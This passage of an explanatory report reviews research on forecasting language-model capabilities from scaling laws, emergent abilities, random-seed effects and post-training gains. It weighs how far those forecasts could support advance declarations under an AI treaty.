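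The 15 hardest problems were not in any group. If a small model almost never solves a problem, its pass rate is difficult or impossible to estimate, and there is no trend to extend. This gap matters for a treaty about dangerous abilities because the most relevant tasks are often ones that current models cannot do.

OpenAI also gave an example where extending the trend from earlier models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would fail. In the Hindsight Neglect test, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict and said it planned to register forecasts for a range of them before future large runs.

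### From loss to accuracy in two steps

A general loss covers many kinds of text, so researchers who want to predict a particular test score often do it in two steps. They use model size and training data to predict the loss on the test's correct answers, then use this task loss to predict accuracy.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The researchers trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of data for each size. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the computation used for the two large models.

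To calculate the task loss, the researchers gave a model a question followed by the correct answer and measured how improbable the model found that answer. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to these losses. For the step to accuracy they used an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

A weak model has a high task loss, and its accuracy is near the floor $b$, the level expected from random guessing. As the loss falls past the midpoint $L_0$, accuracy rises at a rate that depends on $k$ and then levels off near $a + b$. The researchers fitted this curve to about 1,400 points from the ladder's finished models and checkpoints.

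On four of the eight tests, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. The table shows each error as a share of the model's actual accuracy.

| Test | What it covers | Error, 7B model | Error, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 1.3% | 0.7% |
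| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier questions | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder questions | 16.9% | 17.5% |

How hard a test is for people is a poor guide to how hard its scores are to forecast. MMLU includes professional law and medicine, yet Bhagia and colleagues predicted its scores far better than those for elementary science. Noise was a better guide. Tests whose loss fluctuated more over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model tended to have larger errors in the step from loss to accuracy (a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B model). The number of questions probably matters too. OpenBookQA has only 500, so even a perfect forecast of a model's underlying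 ability could miss its measured score by 4 points through chance alone. A developer can check both the noise and the number of questions before the large run, and could tell a treaty body which of its forecasts are weak.

The results also show how errors pass from one step to the next. On ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss for the 7B model was off by 7.0%, and the accuracy curve would have been off by 7.6% even with the true loss. Together, these errors put the predicted accuracy off by 16.9%. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss was off by 11.7%, but the predicted accuracy was off by only 4.2%.

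The experiment was easier than forecasting a finished product's performance in two ways. First, Bhagia and colleagues scored the models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer. The usual format asks a model to choose A, B, C or D, which models below several billion parameters cannot do reliably, so the small models' scores in that format offered little to extrapolate from. Second, the researchers tested the large models at the end of the main stage of pre-training, before a shorter final stage on a different mix of data.

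### Sorting the questions by difficulty

Some questions in a test are easy even for small models, scores on others improve steadily as models grow, and the rest show no progress until models are much larger. A single curve for the whole test treats all the questions as if they improved together. Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, tried to separate these groups in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025). They used eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters to forecast the scores of a model with 70 billion.

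The method has four stages:

1. Run each small model many times on every question (100 times, for example) and record how often it succeeds. Each question then has a list of pass rates, from the smallest model to the largest.
2. Group questions with similar lists, and fit a separate curve to each group.
3. Discard the groups that show no usable trend, and extend the curves for the rest to the size of the large model.
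4. Convert the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole test.

The curve for each group is

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)\,e^{-aC^{-b}-c}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing and $c$ lowers the ceiling, since even a very large model may fail on questions that are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. Grouping reduces the problem with averages of logarithms described above, because the formula assumes that the questions in a group are about equally hard.

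The share of questions with a usable trend was 94% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; 81% for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; and 52% for BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The published errors on eight complete tests average 1.63 points, although the abstract gives 1.36, and the largest is 2.38. When the team used a general loss as the intermediate step instead, the average error was 5.29 points and the largest was 9.39.

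Much of this accuracy comes from the last stage, which converts a score on the predictable questions into a score on the whole test. For this step, Xu and colleagues used an existing model as a reference, either one of their own or Qwen2-72B, an open model about as large as the one they were forecasting. Without a reference model, the average error rose to 3.96 points and the largest to 8.80. A developer that is catching up with others can usually find a suitable reference, but the developer of the world's most capable model cannot, and that developer's forecast would matter most for a treaty.

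The trials also required substantial computation. Judging by the published model sizes and token counts, the eight small models together used about 5% as much as the large one, and the largest of the eight used nearly 4%. For the invented run of $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 5% would be $8.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, close to the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Treaty drafters might have to decide whether trial runs also need to be declared.

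### Going straight from computation to accuracy

Krajewski and Shidani led a team at Apple that skipped the intermediate loss. As Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, report, a two-constant formula fits many tests when the ratio of tokens to parameters is constant:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

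$Q$ is accuracy, which the researchers rescale on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero and a perfect result scores one. If models scored 40% on a hypothetical test with $10^{21}$ FLOP and 60% with $10^{22}$, the negative logarithm of $Q$ would fall from 0.916 to 0.511, a factor of 1.79. Another tenfold increase in compute should reduce it by the same factor, to 0.285, which corresponds to a score of 75%.

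The team trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. It fitted the formula to runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. On ARC-Challenge, one of the two-step curves fitted the small models better than a more flexible direct curve but predicted the large ones less accurately, so a close fit to the trial runs is weak evidence that a forecast is good.

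Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with an average error above 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data. The two teams used different formulas and extrapolated over very different distances. The largest run in the ladder used about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, and the 7B and 13B models used roughly 80 and 200 times as much, compared with at most 6.7 times at Apple. Each result may be right for its own range, but neither shows which method a developer should use to extrapolate by 100 times or more.

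Krajewski and colleagues kept the model design and training settings fixed, left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and tested models only after pre-training. When they repeated the experiment using only general web text, the formula still worked on eight tests, but the models performed at chance on code and mathematics. Models trained with the same number of FLOPs can therefore have very different abilities, depending on the data. The researchers report average errors but no calibrated prediction intervals, which a state would need if it had to declare the probability that a model will stay below some score.

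### Why many tests resist forecasting

Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from a model's scale because of how they are calculated, and better curve fitting does not remove this problem. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) traced it using five model families and twelve tests. For each question, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, compares it with the probabilities of the few listed wrong answers, and records only whether the correct answer came out highest. The result becomes less closely related to the model's scale at each step.

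In an invented example, a small model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, with the rest spread over other text, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct answer 20% and the same wrong answer 25%, so it gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the correct answer is lower (1.61, down from 2.30). To forecast the score, a developer would also need to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

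Schaeffer and colleagues think scaling laws for wrong answers might be achievable, but the ladder experiments suggest that this will take some work. Bhagia and colleagues also tried an intermediate loss that accounts for the wrong answers. For the 13B model, it reduced the prediction error on OpenBookQA from 7.8% to 0.2% but increased it on MMLU from 0.7% to 20.2%.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) poses the broadest challenge. It re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that 18 of them (39%) showed a simple relationship between loss and performance, one that becomes a straight line after the loss is transformed. On the other tests, performance worsened as models grew, improved and then declined, jumped suddenly, or showed a noisy trend or none at all.

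The relationship between loss and test scores also depended on which text was used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. RedPajama seemed to produce better models for a given loss when they measured loss on C4, but C4 seemed better when they measured loss on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

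They then compared ten tests that two research groups had both used, and on three of them the groups' results showed different trends. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer can fix that last problem by training a wider range of trial models.

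### How both sets of findings can hold

The successful forecasts and the failures are compatible, mainly because the successful forecasters chose what to predict. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. Bhagia and colleagues excluded the tests BoolQ and Winogrande because the results were too noisy. At ByteDance, Xu and colleagues extrapolated only the groups of questions with a usable trend, and at Apple, Krajewski and colleagues ignored runs that scored near chance. Lourie and colleagues, by contrast, counted every test in their sample, including the bad ones. The exclusions are sensible when building a forecast, but an average error of 2 points on chosen tests is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast would be on a test that nobody has checked.

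They also applied a stricter standard, classing a sudden, S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, whereas the ladder method uses an S-shaped curve on purpose. Such a curve can work if the small models already cover the start of the rise, but not if they all still score at chance. The developer may not know which is the case.

The remaining difference is what the researchers held constant. Successful forecasters trained their small models with the same data mix and design as the large one, and measured everything in the same way. Lourie and colleagues compared models across datasets and research groups, where these things varied. Krajewski and colleagues similarly conclude that scores become predictable when the data mix is fixed and computation exceeds a threshold that depends on the test. The threshold is a serious limitation for a developer with a small trial budget,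 because the developer can find it only by training models large enough to cross it.

Newer work has reduced some of the errors without removing these conditions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each next token in an expert's written solution, rather than whether it can solve the problem itself. One measure is how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the solution's tokens well, so this approach provides a signal even when the test score is stuck at chance.

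Patel and colleagues used the early part of one 7B model's training to predict its final accuracy on ten tests, after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computation. However, a simpler method was more accurate on five of the ten tests, and on OpenBookQA the new method missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from computation was almost exact. All of these forecasts follow a single model through its own training, so they cannot be made until the run is under way. Patel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the curves also hold from small models to large ones, as an advance declaration would require.

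Before a run, their approach can help a developer choose the better of two datasets, but it does not predict how high the large model will score. They ranked 25 candidate datasets using models of only 4 million parameters, which used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed for a 1-billion-parameter model, and put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order.

The same study also weakens the case for comparing different developers' models by loss. Across 18 reasoning models from six families, the ranking by loss on web text had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking on hard reasoning tests. A combination of the new measures had a correlation of 0.81. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged a similar difficulty with perplexity. Loss is a much better guide to a developer's next model, if it is trained in the same way, than to a rival's model.

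### What a developer can forecast well

A developer that keeps its recipe unchanged can forecast the loss of a much larger pre-training run, as OpenAI did from a ten-thousandth of the computation. By recipe, researchers mean the model's design, its mix of data and its training settings. The developer can also forecast scores on tests for which its trial models already show a clear trend, usually to within a few points. The published record looks like this:

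| Forecast | Size of the jump from the largest trial run | Average error in test scores | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | At least 1,000 times | No figure published | Most of HumanEval |
| Bhagia and colleagues, 7B and 13B models | About 80 and 200 times | About 4 points | 8 |
| Xu and colleagues, 70B model | About 27 times | 1.6 points | 8 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, up to 17B | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points | 12 |

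The tests and models differ from row to row, so the rows don't give a fair comparison of the methods. They do show how little public evidence there is at the scale a treaty would cover. Apart from GPT-4, whose computation OpenAI did not disclose, the largest target is ByteDance's 70B model, at about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The invented run of $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is about 45 times as large. Companies may have better private records, and a treaty body could ask to see them.

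The condition about the recipe is also harder to meet than it sounds, because developers often switch to higher-quality data in the last part of pre-training, when scores can rise quickly. Xu and colleagues warn that their method does not cover this part. A developer could repeat its trial runs with the switch included, which would take more compute but keep the forecast valid. If it changes the data in the middle of the large run, the trial runs no longer match the model it is training, and it would need new ones before it could vouch for its declared scores.

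## Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

Even a developer that keeps its training recipe unchanged has no trend to extrapolate if all its trial models score at chance. The scores would look the same whether the ability will appear in the next model or never. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how many abilities really appear suddenly and how many only seem to because of how tests are scored.

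### The first examples

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores stay close to chance up to some scale, then rise well above chance. That scale varied widely between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, with about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, took about a hundred times as much compute. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models still scored at chance level, and only Google's PaLM, at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, scored above it.

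GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective caused its failure on Word in Context, and they suggested training a different kind of model of similar size. Google's team later succeeded with a much larger model without making such a design change. The earlier flat results had given experts little evidence of what would improve performance.

The scale at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. Google's LaMDA needed about $10^{23}$ FLOP to do arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with less than a quarter of that. Wei and colleagues also expected better training data to reduce the computation needed. A treaty therefore could not simply list the computation at which each ability appears.

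*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem for policy. A developer can calculate how much a larger training run will lower the loss, which makes the investment attractive, but can't predict which specific abilities the model will gain. The paper compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

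Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that some abilities stay unknown until somebody happens to give the model an input that calls for them. A developer can't use a curve to predict these abilities, because there is no way to forecast the score on a test that nobody has thought to write.

The models in these examples date from 2020 to 2022, and today's leading models can do all of the tasks without difficulty. The examples are still useful as a record of what developers could see before an ability appeared.

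### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring. (Schaeffer later led the study of multiple-choice tests described in the previous section.) Suppose an answer has $n$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and the errors are independent, then

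$$P(\text{credit}) = p^{n}$$

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of correct tokens per answer rises from eight to almost ten, while the model's score rises from about 10% to 90%. The model in the first row gets half the tokens in each answer right, but it would usually score zero on a 200-question test.

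The same reasoning makes the jump in GPT-3's addition scores look less abrupt. If every answer had four digits, each equally likely to be right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95% per digit. That is still a large improvement, but a developer could have anticipated it.

Schaeffer's team tested the idea on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring rule but added many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of score. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the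 other only for ranking the correct option highest.

A forecaster can extrapolate the smooth quantity that underlies the jump, but the forecast has to be precise. Since the loss per token is $L = -\ln p$, the chance of getting all $n$ tokens right is $e^{-nL}$. If the predicted loss is 0.02 too high, the predicted score will be about 18% too low for a 10-token answer and less than a seventh of the true score for a 100-token answer.

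Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that has learned to carry digits tends to get a whole sum right, while one that hasn't will get several digits wrong. When errors cluster like this, perfect answers are more common than the formula predicts, so a forecast based on per-token accuracy is too low.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation themselves. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

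*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared test scores with pre-training loss instead of model size. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and ran the checkpoints on twelve tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics problems in both languages), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

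They repeated the comparison for MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option showed the same turning point. The other measure was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. It did improve before the turning point, but Du and colleagues explain why this was no sign of ability. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

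$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

Assigning equal probability to four answer options gives a Brier score of 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse, and it can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. None of the models did better than 0.75 until their loss fell below about 2.2. This pattern complicates Schaeffer's finding that jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared under the Brier score, because a smooth curve is useful to a forecaster only if its early part measures progress on the task.

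Du's team also trained 28 smaller models, each with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens. By the rule $C \approx 6ND$, none used more than about $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. All of them scored close to chance on the same four tests. Despite having plenty of data, a developer with only these models would have seen no sign of what the 32-billion-parameter model could do.

If $\eta$ is the loss at which an ability appears, then the score above chance is

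$$s(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & L < \eta \\ 0 & L \ge \eta \end{cases}$$

A developer that knew $\eta$ could compare it with the loss it expects from the planned run. The comparison would often be inconclusive, because two fits to largely the same trial runs can differ by 0.086 in the loss they predict for a large model. Usually, nobody knows $\eta$ until some model has crossed it. Another developer's value doesn't help much, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides it into tokens. The figure of 2.2, for example, applies only to Du's models.

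### When chance decides

The argument so far relies on the assumption that two models with the same design, data and computation end up with the same abilities. But training also depends on a random seed, a number that sets the model's initial parameters and often the order of its data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they can't see how much the seed affects its abilities.

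In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, some models could do it, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose fairly gradually with model size, apart from an abrupt start between two layers and three, but the most common result jumped. Somebody who trained one model of each size could therefore have seen either a sudden breakthrough or a steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

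The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so strict scoring had not created them.

Training a large language model hundreds of times costs too much, so Zhao's team approximated it with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They made 80 versions of each by resetting the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's versions split into two groups. Some scored near 0% because they did not answer in the right format, and others scored 25% or more. All 80 versions of the larger model scored roughly at chance or better. The training loss showed no such split, so an accurate forecast of loss would not have predicted which group a version would fall into. The experiment mostly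 concerns how models relearn an answer format, and it can't show how often random seeds matter in a full-scale run.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation in language models that other researchers had trained from scratch. They used ten seeds for each of five sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at both 160 and 410 million parameters did. Those that learned it did so at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

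The ability appeared at the same time as changes in attention, the mechanism by which a model selects which earlier tokens to use. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. The earlier checkpoint apparently lacked only a small part of what the task required.

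For a declaration, this means that a single predicted score can be misleading even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Let $q$ be the probability that a run acquires an ability, $s_1$ the score if it does and $s_0$ the score if it doesn't. The average over many runs is

$$\bar{s} = q\,s_1 + (1-q)\,s_0$$

With invented values of $q = 0.3$, $s_1 = 80\%$ and $s_0 = 25\%$, the average is 41.5%, a score that almost no run would produce. The most likely score is 25%, but a developer declaring only that score would leave out a 30% chance of a far more capable model. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting both how likely a run is to succeed and how well a successful run will perform.

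A safety margin like the one weapon designers could use also works less well for abilities that appear suddenly. If a model's score can land in either of two widely separated groups, lowering the target slightly makes a high score a little less likely, but a high score would still be just as far above the limit.

Estimating $q$ from small models takes many runs. If a developer trains ten trial models and all ten fail, the true chance of success could still be about 26%, since at that rate ten out of ten would fail one time in twenty. The chance would also be different at full size. The evidence from Qwen and Pythia suggests that luck matters less once a model is well past the size at which an ability first becomes possible. But if no existing model has the ability, the developer can't assume that the planned run will be well past that size.

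### Fine-tuning as an early signal

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models that still fail. If researchers fine-tune a model on examples of a task, the ability appears in weaker models than it does with prompting alone, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. Let $D$ be the number of examples and $E$ the pre-training loss at which scores begin to rise. The team fitted

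$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the prediction against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their threshold for success. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made the prediction. The table compares the computation used to train the most capable model they needed for the prediction with the computation used to train the first model that showed the ability.

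| Test | What it covers | How far ahead, in computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Academic and professional subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1.9 times |

To predict an ability that first appears at $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the size of the invented run, a developer would need a model trained with about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the best of these cases and $9 \times 10^{25}$ in the worst. That model might also need a declaration. A developer could use its previous model if that model had the same design and data. Snell and colleagues say their results fall far short of the 1,000-fold jump in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, which covered tasks that small models could already do to some extent.

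The test of success was also fairly generous, because an error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a further experiment, Snell's team fine-tuned LLaMA 2, a family of open models from Meta, on APPS, a set of hard programming problems that it almost never solved. They predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest version, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that this would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, and probably between 250 and 500 billion. They could not check the forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model of that size was available. By their estimate, a loss difference of 0.15 corresponds to more than four times as many parameters, so an error of 0.1 is not small, although many of the errors on the four tests were well below that.

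Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning makes an ability appear earlier. They warn that the method may fail for models with a different architecture or training method, and for agents that must combine many skills. To predict a dangerous ability, the developer would also need worked examples of the dangerous task and would have to train models on them. If the method worked, it would produce a small model with part of the ability that the treaty was meant to control.

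### Signals from inside a run

Two newer methods predict sudden changes or irregular scores better, but only after training has begun. In the single-author paper *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seeds and tracked an internal component that attends to the previous token. Models need this component before they can learn to continue repeated patterns. The time it formed predicted the order in which the models acquired that ability almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically about 15% of the training run in advance. But when Howe blocked the ability, the component still formed and gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A stricter rule based on more of the mechanism avoided this. The approach requires a known precursor, and nobody has published one for designing a weapon or attacking a computer network.

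Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 open training runs to learn the varied ways scores develop, instead of choosing a curve in advance. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tests with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual S-shaped curve. Its ranges, meant to contain the result 80% of the time, did so 77.6% of the time. Most of the models were small and their scores changed little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score would have missed by only 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. Such forecasts could help a developer correct a declaration, but they come too late to be the basis of the first one.

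### Tiers that depend on a whole task

Schaeffer's objection explains many jumps in test scores, but the jumps still matter for a treaty because tiers often describe completed tasks. For example, OpenAI's Critical tier for cybersecurity includes a model that can plan and carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal. A model that gets stuck at the last step has not carried out the attack. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore be the right way to measure whether a model has reached such a tier, even though it may hide gradual progress.

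Suppose an attack needs 50 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step with a probability of 0.95 would finish about 8% of its attempts. At 0.98 it would finish 36%, and at 0.99 about 61%. A developer that forecast 0.98 when the true figure was 0.99 would therefore underestimate the attack's success rate by about 24 percentage points. An attacker could also try more than once. With 20 independent attempts, even the 8% model would succeed at least once about 80% of the time, so a model that scores low on the whole task may already be dangerous.

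The developer could instead forecast performance on each step, provided it knows before the run which steps matter and can measure them in small models. This is easy for addition, because anyone can check each digit. For a dangerous task, experts would first have to agree on the steps and on whether a model that can do each one separately can also combine them. If every trial model fails at one essential step, the developer may have no basis for predicting whether the finished model will reach the tier, even if its forecasts for the other 49 steps are good.

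## How post-training and tools change the forecast

Most of the forecasts described so far are for models tested straight after pre-training, but a treaty's tiers would apply to the finished system. A developer can make that system more capable without more pre-training by doing more reinforcement learning, letting the model reason for longer when people use it, or giving it better tools and software.

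### A better model from less computation

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet it did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that trend, its pre-training would have taken about $10^{27}$ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A forecaster who knew only how much compute OpenAI planned to use would have expected a weaker model than GPT-4.5.

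Epoch AI attributes the result to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent \$200 million on pre-training and \$2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to \$20 million, keep post-training at \$2 million, and get the same performance. The factor of ten varies between tests, and Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate based on limited data. The amounts of compute behind both models are also uncertain.

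A developer could also use the same techniques to get a much more capable model while declaring about the same number of FLOPs. It would keep the \$200 million of pre-training and change only its post-training methods. Even if it also spent ten times as much on post-training, its total cost would rise by only 9%.

### The best scores at a given level of compute

One way to allow for post-training is to look at what developers have achieved with it in practice. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores on six tests for about 5,000 models, mostly from a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested about 2,400 more themselves. The models date from 2022 to 2026, and many are different post-trained versions of the same base model. For each test, the researchers compared the scores with the compute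 used to pre-train the base model and estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models with that much pre-training do not exceed. They described it with an S-shaped curve:

$$q_{0.98}(z) = y_0 + \frac{H}{1 + e^{-(a + \beta z)}}, \qquad z = \log_{10} C$$

$C$ is the pre-training compute in FLOPs, $y_0$ is the lowest score on the curve, and $y_0 + H$ is the highest. The constants $a$ and $\beta$ determine where the curve rises and how steeply. Since $\beta$ cannot be negative, the boundary never falls as compute increases.

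The researchers placed the curve near the top of the scores by penalising errors unequally. A model 5 points above the curve counts 49 times as much as one 5 points below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models are above it. Because outliers are common, they did not use the highest score at each level.

| Test | What it covers | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP |
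|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition mathematics problems in MATH | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a boundary fitted to older models would hold for newer ones. They divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025, then fitted the boundary to each period and checked it against the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of newer models at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six tests, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a fixed score that ignored compute.

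An error of 2 percentage points is large because only 2% of models are supposed to exceed the boundary. The actual share could be 0% or 4%. This measure also doesn't reflect how far above the boundary those models scored, although a second measure that includes the distance was stable on the same four tests.

The mathematics boundary kept rising. In a related fit that included release dates, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Post-training probably explains much of the difference, since base models already scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the other test on which the older boundary was too low. If a dangerous ability depends more on multi-step reasoning than on knowledge, its boundary may well rise as the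 mathematics boundary did.

An upper boundary suits a declaration better than an average does. The average includes models with careless or outdated post-training, and a developer planning a major run intends to do better. Anyone who obtains the parameters can also post-train the model again, so a tier based on typical results could soon be too low. A forecast that is too low leaves a dangerous model without the protection it needs, while one that is too high mainly wastes money. The fit likewise penalizes low forecasts more than high ones. The boundary also rises steadily with compute, while base models' scores often fall from one model to a larger one.

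However, the boundary describes a large and varied group of models. A leading developer's next model is not a random draw from that group, so its chance of exceeding the boundary could be far higher than 2%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary would be higher if some type of model missing from their data consistently did better.

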